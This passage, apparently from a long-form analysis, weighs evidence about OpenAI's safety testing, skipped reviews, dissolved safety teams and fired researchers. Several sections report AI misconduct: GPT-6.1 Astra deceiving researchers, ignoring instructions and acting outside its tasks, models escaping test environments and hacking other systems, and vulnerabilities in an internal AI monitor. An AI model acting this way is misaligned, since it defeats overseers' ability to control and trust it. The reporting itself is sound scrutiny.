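Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023, cited GPT-4o at the same hearing as an example of how fragile internal safeguards are "when money is on the line". She too had left before the launch and was referring to concerns that others had raised, so her remark doesn't count as a second source.

Five days before the hearing, OpenAI had introduced o1, a model better at logic and mathematics. Saunders told the senators that it was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Kahn and colleagues reported a dispute over this launch too. According to one source, Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as its training ended, largely to convince investors in a funding round that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready, but they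 lost the argument. At the beginning of October, staff were still working on "post-training", the stage that makes a model's answers more helpful and safer and normally ends before a launch.

OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said the o1 release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o because nobody reported how long the testing lasted, and some of the staff's objections were about inconsistent performance, which is a reason to delay a product but not necessarily a safety problem.

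### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial "whether OpenAI and Sam Altman rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman brought the launch forward after learning of Google's event. It alleges that the company then compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", which it calls the "Seven-Day Safety Review", and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

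A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, and much of this section repeats press reports. The lawyers quote the Post's anonymous employee on the party, the preparedness team's admission that the timing was squeezed, and Saunders and Leike. They also claim that OpenAI had planned months of tests, which neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported. They cite nothing for their claim that Altman himself did the overruling, and in Kahn and colleagues' account it was Murati who refused to move the date. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, but showing that would take evidence from inside the company.

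It is also unclear whether more time would have helped. The tests the Post described were for catastrophic dangers such as help with bioweapons. The family's case concerns what ChatGPT said to a distressed teenager over months of conversation, which a bioweapons test, however thorough, would not have examined.

The lawyers have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. They cite OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. In the tests described there, GPT-4o responded correctly every time testers asked it a single question about self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it.

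If they are right, the test's design was as much at fault as the lack of time. Another month of single questions would have produced more perfect scores. With a longer schedule, someone might have noticed that the test was too easy, but OpenAI maintains that it learned about the weakness gradually. On the day the family sued, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The 73.5 percent also comes from tests published more than a year after the launch. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o by then, so the original version might have scored differently.

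The family amended the suit in October 2025 and asked for a jury trial, according to TIME. In June 2026 the plaintiffs in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) made the same accusation, that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Both complaints quote the same anonymous employee about the party. Because all three lawsuits share one source, the new complaints don't strengthen the account of that week. A trial could strengthen it, because the plaintiffs could demand the test schedule and question the people who worked to it.

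### After GPT-4o

In July 2024, Held promised more time for testing. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk from months to days. The "months" presumably refer to models older than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks had taken only a week. Better automation could explain some of the change, but it does little to shorten a trial with human volunteers. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI either didn't keep the promise or believed it could do the same work faster.

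OpenAI has also delayed launches for testing. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model due out the following week, writing that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The model was open-weight, so anyone would be able to download it and run it on their own machines. The case for testing it before release was unusually strong, because OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT after a bad launch but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

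The next delay involved the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the coming model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It expanded the safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra 27 days later. That day, the company confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use. The strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

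The extra testing alone may have lasted several times as long as the whole GPT-4o testing window. But the delay followed a warning from OpenAI's own evaluations. It suggests that the company will extend testing after an alarming result, but is weaker evidence of how much time it allows when the first results look fine.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI went further and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The model would have handled more complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Journal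 that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). The New York Times also reported the cancellation (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

This is the best evidence against the charge that OpenAI always puts products first. The testers had enough time to find serious problems, and managers gave up a planned launch because of what they found, whereas in May 2024 the fallback plan had guaranteed a launch whatever the tests showed. If products always came first, OpenAI would have trained the deception out of the model as far as it could and launched on schedule.

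The cancellation is less useful as evidence about the length of testing. It is hard to overlook a model that deceives its testers and exceeds its instructions, whereas the worry about short testing is that it will miss dangers that stay hidden for weeks. OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it would have in 2024. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company already had a new flagship to sell, and customers had never used the improved model it cancelled.

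OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It then cancelled the October launch. Within a week of that news, on 3 October, David Robinson resigned, complaining that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next with too little care.

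## Safety reviews said to have been skipped

In the disputes over GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI could at least reply that staff had tested the models before launch. A company cannot give that answer if a model reaches the public without the review its own rules require. People who worked at OpenAI have described two such episodes, both involving versions of GPT-4. Microsoft has admitted testing an early GPT-4 on users in India without the review. The GPT-4 Turbo case is less clear, because the model probably did get its review and the dispute is about what Altman said beforehand.

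### The Deployment Safety Board

Both episodes concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its investor and supplier of computing power. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulator asked for them. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product.

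Before the board decided, staff prepared a file recording which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The file included results from adversarial testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. In a statement to the British government, OpenAI (2023) said that the board approved deployments by either OpenAI or Microsoft, so it could keep a model out of Microsoft's Bing search engine as well as out of ChatGPT. The board had no say over whether to train a model. The statement didn't name the board's members, so readers couldn't tell how many came from each company or whether any also ran products.

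Microsoft did a second review of its own after putting the model into a product, because it could add protections at that stage. In Bing Chat, for instance, it filtered answers and limited the length of conversations.

A review board can only judge what people bring to it. Suppose the makers of Heron supply the model to a search company, whose engineers show its answers to one user in a thousand for two weeks to see whether it improves their results. Members of the public are then using a model nobody has approved, but the engineers consider this an experiment and plan to file for approval before the full launch. The board may never hear of the test unless the rules cover small tests or the software blocks unapproved models.

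### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was not yet public, and that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

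A Microsoft spokesman at first told the newspaper that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, the company looked again and acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Few examples in the dispute are this well supported. Kokotajlo spoke on the record and specified the product, the country and the missing approval. His account was secondhand, but Microsoft later confirmed part of it, and the admission is more convincing because the company had first denied the story. The admission covers only the model and the missing review, not Kokotajlo's claim that the board found out and let Microsoft carry on, which is more damaging to OpenAI.

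The admission also casts doubt on how the companies had presented the board. In October 2023 OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment" and said it had learned valuable lessons from the board's review. It didn't mention India, where, by Microsoft's later account, an early version of GPT-4 had already reached the public without the board's review.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Microsoft reported any injuries, and GPT-4's abilities were modest by later standards. In the same statement, OpenAI reported that outside security experts had found the model poor at exploiting software flaws, and that early versions had failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The test in India was therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it still bypassed the people responsible for reviewing such results before users got the model.

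### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, comes from Mira Murati's sworn video testimony, which a jury watched in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Altman had told Murati that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no".

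According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If that summary of her testimony is right, nobody skipped the review. Her complaint is that Altman misreported the legal advice on whether the model needed one.

Ilya Sutskever had made the same complaint in 2023, in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", where DSB stands for the Deployment Safety Board. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that in October 2025, questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he agreed that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon about the matter and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone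 through the safety board, so the memo doesn't independently support Murati's account.

The lawyer also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but that his knowledge was second-hand. He said he had learned no new facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

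The allegation therefore depends on Murati's testimony. She is a strong witness because she took part in the conversation and testified under oath, though she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. A written note of the legal advice would show whether Altman misstated it. If he did, he might have misunderstood Kwon rather than lied. People can reasonably disagree about whether an update to a model the board has already approved needs new approval, and a lawyer's informal answer to that question is easy to repeat inaccurately.

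### Former staff in court

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He also owned a rival, xAI, so he stood to gain from testimony that made OpenAI look careless.

His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team until the company closed it in late 2024. The Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

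Campbell saw this change from inside the company and described it under oath. But a company that had launched ChatGPT was bound to spend more attention on products. Supporting the charge also requires knowing whether safety work shrank as a result or the product side simply grew faster. Her remark about the directors is easier to check because their careers are public.

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This is hard to reconcile with her testimony that the mission would be difficult to achieve without the work of the teams OpenAI had closed, because one of them, Superalignment, had planned to use vast amounts of compute.

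OpenAI's main defence, which Altman gave at the trial, was that only a for-profit structure could fund AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He has a point, because somebody has to pay for the chips that safety researchers want. But OpenAI's need for money doesn't explain how it divided the chips it bought.

The jury also saw video testimony from Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until she resigned in November 2023. She said OpenAI's structure was designed to resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. If directors can't rely on the chief executive's word that a model has passed its safety checks, they have to verify it themselves, and part-time directors seldom know which models to ask about.

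David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, criticized skipped reviews most harshly, but he was a paid expert on nonprofits and had not witnessed the events. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Lawyers also asked him about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without a review, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms.

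Schizer's principle is sensible, since a driver who runs a red light does wrong even if the road is empty. But he was answering a hypothetical and did not know whether Altman had skipped the review. Murati's testimony, as AI Directory summarises it, contradicts that part of Molo's premise.

Miller (2026) reported that several witnesses for OpenAI disputed the claim that it had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One, the company's "chief futurist", testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety.

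OpenAI defeated Elon Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026, after nine jurors deliberated for about two hours. They found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

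The verdict therefore decided nothing about safety, including whether Altman had misled Murati. A win for Musk might not have settled that question either, because jurors could have ruled on his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without deciding whether a particular model had needed a review.

### A priority, a mistake or a partner's act

The review in India was missing, but that supports the charge against OpenAI only if OpenAI was responsible and had put the product first. Microsoft ran the test, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI was the more cautious of the two companies. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft had gone ahead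 anyway.

OpenAI also bears some responsibility, because it supplied the model and shared control of a board with authority over Microsoft's deployments. If the board knew about the test and did nothing, as Kokotajlo said, OpenAI's representatives on it share the blame for what followed. The board's minutes from late 2022 and early 2023 could show whether he was right.

It may also have been an honest mistake. In a 2023 statement, Microsoft described releasing Bing Chat in stages as a safety measure, because the company could fix problems before more people met them. An engineer who thought this way could have seen a small test in one country as a careful step, and not as a "deployment" at all. The denial in June 2024 fits this reading, since it suggests that Microsoft tracked its tests so poorly that its own spokesman didn't know which model had been in one. The denial would also fit a cover-up,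 but a company determined to hide the test is unlikely to have confirmed it later.

Showing that the companies put the product first would require evidence that somebody knew a review was due and skipped it to save time or get ahead of a competitor. Neither Kokotajlo's account nor Microsoft's admission provides that evidence. Repeated missed reviews would also support the charge, because a company that cares about its rules should make the same mistake less often after the first time. GPT-4 Turbo, the obvious candidate for a second case, probably did go through the board. On this evidence, a partner's carelessness is the most likely explanation for what happened in India. That is still a serious failing in a safeguard that both companies had described to a government as a strength.

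### OpenAI's later review bodies

OpenAI said in October 2023 that the joint board's role might change as the company developed its Preparedness Framework, and it has since built up its own review process. Under the version of the framework that OpenAI published that December, executives would decide after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but the board of directors could reverse their decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

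In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee that could at first only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that when Altman left it that September, the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

The committee's new powers should help in a case like GPT-4 Turbo, because directors who supervise evaluations themselves rely less on the chief executive to tell them whether a model needs one. The powers would do less to prevent another test like the one in India, because they concern OpenAI's own evaluations and launches, whereas the joint board's authority explicitly covered deployments by Microsoft.

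## Safety teams dissolved and safety staff dismissed

A review committee can act only on what safety staff find and are willing to report. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on safety or on preparing for AGI, and in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers. Critics argue that these decisions show the company's priorities better than its public statements, because they determine who is left to slow a launch.

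### The argument from structure

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) made this argument within days of OpenAI disbanding its Superalignment team. Salib, a law professor, noted that the company had warned for years that AI smarter than people could be disastrous, and that in 2023 Altman signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. OpenAI created the team to solve the problem before such systems arrived, then disbanded it ten months later with the problem unsolved.

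Salib also thought it mattered who had left. For a researcher who feared advanced AI, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work, since it had the strongest models to study. Salib could see no reason for Leike and Sutskever to give that up unless OpenAI had really stopped supporting safety work.

Salib found the more innocent explanations unconvincing. One was that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but he argued that both men could have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. Another was that OpenAI had sincerely changed its mind about the danger, but he thought ten months was too short a time to justify disbanding the team, whatever the company had learned.

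This deals well with the idea that the team was obsolete, but the claim about motives is too strong. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and lost, which is reason enough to leave a company, and when he left he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. The team's two leaders also resigned before OpenAI dissolved it, and the company had to do something with the people who remained.

Salib also treats the end of the team as the end of its work. Suppose the makers of Heron break up a safety team of twenty. The company could use the same announcement for two different outcomes. If eighteen of the staff join the groups that train the models and continue the same experiments, the work has changed little. If ten leave and the other ten spend their days fixing complaints about the current chatbot, the long-term research has ended.

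Labs can reasonably argue for spreading safety researchers across other teams, because researchers who sit with the engineers training a model can suggest changes months before launch, while a separate team may not see the model until it is nearly finished. But the researchers may then report to managers whose success depends on delivering the model. They also lose a leader who can argue for their compute, and outsiders can no longer compare what the safety team was promised with what it got.

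### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

The Superalignment team had roughly 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into broader research efforts. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI presented this as a way to stop isolating the researchers from the rest of its research arm.

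Daniel Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, told Goldman that some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams, where the company let them work on similar projects. This is good evidence that some of the work continued, since it weakens his own case. But he also said that many of their colleagues had left the company.

By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, meaning the long-term dangers of very powerful AI, and only about 16 remained in August 2024. Goldman named eight who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Together, those ten people make up most of the roughly 14 departures implied by his count, so the loss was real even if the total is off by a few.

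The count has several weaknesses. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he followed most of the departures from outside, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. Goldman's article doesn't include Kokotajlo's list of 30 people or his criteria for including them. The figures track one group over time, so they exclude anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left. Kokotajlo acknowledged that OpenAI also had staff working on the safety of current models, but the figures exclude them.

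It would also help to know how many people normally leave. At a turnover of 20 percent a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Fourteen is far more than that, but the months after Altman's firing and return were unusual, so a fair comparison would use the turnover among OpenAI's other researchers over the same period.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He suspected they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Goldman noted that OpenAI had recently hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives. These hires show that the commercial side was growing, but they don't by themselves show that anyone took resources from safety.

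However, OpenAI's growth does affect the proportions. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later. A group of thirty people was almost 4 percent of the staff in 2023. A year later, it would have been less than 2 percent if OpenAI had replaced everyone who left, and about 1 percent if it had replaced no one.

OpenAI didn't respond to Goldman at first. In a statement added to the article the next day, a spokesperson defended the company's record and said "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson didn't dispute Kokotajlo's number or give a different one. The number comes from one named insider, but outsiders can partly check it against the publicly known departures.

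### What Brundage and Campbell wrote

OpenAI next dissolved its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle increasingly capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure together with his resignation. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards.

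Brundage said the economists, who had until recently belonged to his team, would work under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other teams would take the remaining staff, and some projects would pass to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company fully supported Brundage's decision and was grateful for his contributions, according to Quartz. That reply doesn't explain why the team had to end.

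He gave several reasons for leaving and said it was hard to rank them. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and he thought people would trust his policy advice more if no AI company employed him. He had already told the company's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wanted to publish more freely. He considered some restrictions on publishing reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much."

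Kokotajlo had made a harsher complaint two months earlier. He told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. The two accounts support the claim that publishing had become harder. If Kokotajlo was right about the cause, OpenAI was protecting its reputation and political interests, which is a different failing from rushing a product.

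The most quoted line in Brundage's post is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He warned that corner-cutting was a problem for the whole industry, because companies expect their rivals to cut corners and can't check whether they have. He encouraged most people to work at OpenAI if they could, and looked forward to seeing it "ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

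Brundage didn't blame products. He may have held back to keep some influence, or because harsh criticism would have put off the safety-minded people he wanted OpenAI to hire, but that is a guess.

Rosie Campbell left a few weeks later. She had studied tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. She was glad that OpenAI had supported this "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but she wrote in her farewell message to colleagues that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she couldn't see a place for herself to continue it inside the company.

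Moving the work to other teams was therefore not a real option for at least one member of AGI Readiness. Work on some of the subjects she listed certainly continued after she left, since OpenAI still tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Less commercially useful subjects, such as AI sentience, were probably harder to place in a team with its own deadlines.

Campbell also wrote that "some of the shifts" of the past year had unsettled her, along with the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She reminded her colleagues that their mission was not simply to build AGI, and that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. She didn't say which shifts she meant, and she didn't mention products or revenue. She linked the shifts to them later, in her testimony for Musk.

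### Mission Alignment and the reorganisation of 2026

OpenAI disbanded Achiam's Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave him the title of chief futurist, according to the technology news site TNW. TNW describes the team as the successor to Superalignment, but it was at least as much the successor to AGI Readiness. It had taken over some of Brundage's projects, and any still running in February lost their team for the second time in less than a year and a half.

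By August, Achiam had left the company too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among several recent departures, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. It also cited a report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation, just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

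When Heidecke left, OpenAI put research and safety under one leader, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told WIRED that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI had made the same argument for integration in 2024 about a single research team, and now applied it to far more of its safety work.

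In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking charge of the separate risks, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether this still counts as a team. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

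TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. This is the most openly commercial explanation given for any of these reorganisations. But companies reorganise many departments before a share sale, and a simpler chain of command could make it easier for a safety chief to stop a launch.

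Something like that happened a few weeks later, when OpenAI, with Jain as its safety chief, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation counts against the view that breaking up or merging safety teams leaves nobody able to resist a launch. It doesn't show whether the dissolved teams' research continued, because catching a misbehaving model before release is different from working out how to control a much stronger one.

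### The dismissals of October 2026

Days after that cancellation, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. David Robinson resigned the same week, although Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection.

All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to inspection. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of deceit. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper that called this check useful but fragile. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact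 for METR, the outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said in its answer to the letter, carried by ABC News, that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

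The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT hadn't acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face. This explanation doesn't fit well with what Korbak says he heard, unless the company objected to what he told METR rather than to the contact itself. METR could help clarify this, since it knows what Korbak sent.

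More details came out two weeks later. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article in The Information about Astra, a model whose design reportedly made it perform better but hid more of its reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The three researchers deny breaking any rules, and in their letter they deny being the source of the article.

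The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. Disappearing messages look suspicious to a leak investigator, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers.

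Both sides could be telling much of the truth. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he evidently did share materials, and the dispute is over what he was allowed to share. The three also complained that OpenAI might be punishing conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. A company can start enforcing a real rule that everybody had been ignoring, or enforce it selectively against people who have become inconvenient. Determining which happened here would require the written policy, the terms of METR's access and a record of how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same thing.

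OpenAI has confirmed the dismissals but hasn't described the conduct behind them, and the researchers have published no evidence for their claim about the company's motive. Even if they are right, OpenAI may have been protecting trade secrets or its reputation more than a launch date.

OpenAI's critics can point to earlier cases. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature. According to a summary by the radio station KFGO, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In each case the company cited misconduct and the employee denied it. This is consistent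 with a pretext, but it is also true of most contested dismissals.

The firings could damage safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Staff who see a guard escort a colleague out and don't learn which rule he broke may decide it is safer not to talk to outside evaluators. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

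That fear is easier to test than a motive. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had spent three weeks in July and August testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI internally. METR reported vulnerabilities in the older version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, which METR had not checked. In October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If the contracts allow at least as much access as METR had that summer, the researchers were probably too pessimistic.

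### The missing headcounts

A few numbers would make the argument about dissolved teams much easier to settle. On the same date each year, a lab could report its total research staff and how many full-time staff work on each of long-term alignment research, testing for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards for current products. It would have to keep the definitions fixed, because otherwise it could hide a shrinking research group by counting people who filter spam as safety staff. It should also report how many safety staff joined, left or moved to other work, with the turnover among its other researchers for comparison.

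After dissolving a team, the lab could also report where its members were working a year later and which of their projects were still running. For Superalignment, this would show whether the researchers who moved to other teams kept doing alignment research or gradually moved into product work. Headcounts can't measure authority, since five people who can delay a launch may matter more than fifty who can't, but they would replace a good deal of guesswork.

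No frontier lab appears to publish such figures. The best available numbers for OpenAI are Kahn's estimate of the Superalignment team's size and Kokotajlo's count of his former colleagues, both from 2024.

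## Releasing first and fixing problems afterwards

A lab could fund its safety researchers well, keep their teams together and finish every planned test, and still find some faults only after a model had done damage. David Robinson thinks OpenAI depends on finding faults this way. In his Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published on 3 October 2026, he mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps.

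### What Robinson was in a position to see

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which he said made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese retelling of the essay.

Few of the people who have left OpenAI had a better view than Robinson of how it launches a model. He oversaw 12 system cards, work that involves collecting the test results, asking the testers what they mean and deciding how to describe the ones that look bad. He would have known which results tended to arrive late and which worries were still unresolved as the launch date approached. He would also have known, from drafting the Framework, what the company was supposed to do about them.

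Robinson probably knew less at first hand about how OpenAI trains its models. In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a Talking Points Memo piece that discusses Robinson's interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, Josh Marshall describes him as neither a programmer nor a data scientist, but the person whose team explained the builders' work to everyone else. Robinson is therefore a strong witness on the rush before a launch, but a weaker one on why a particular safeguard failed during a training run.

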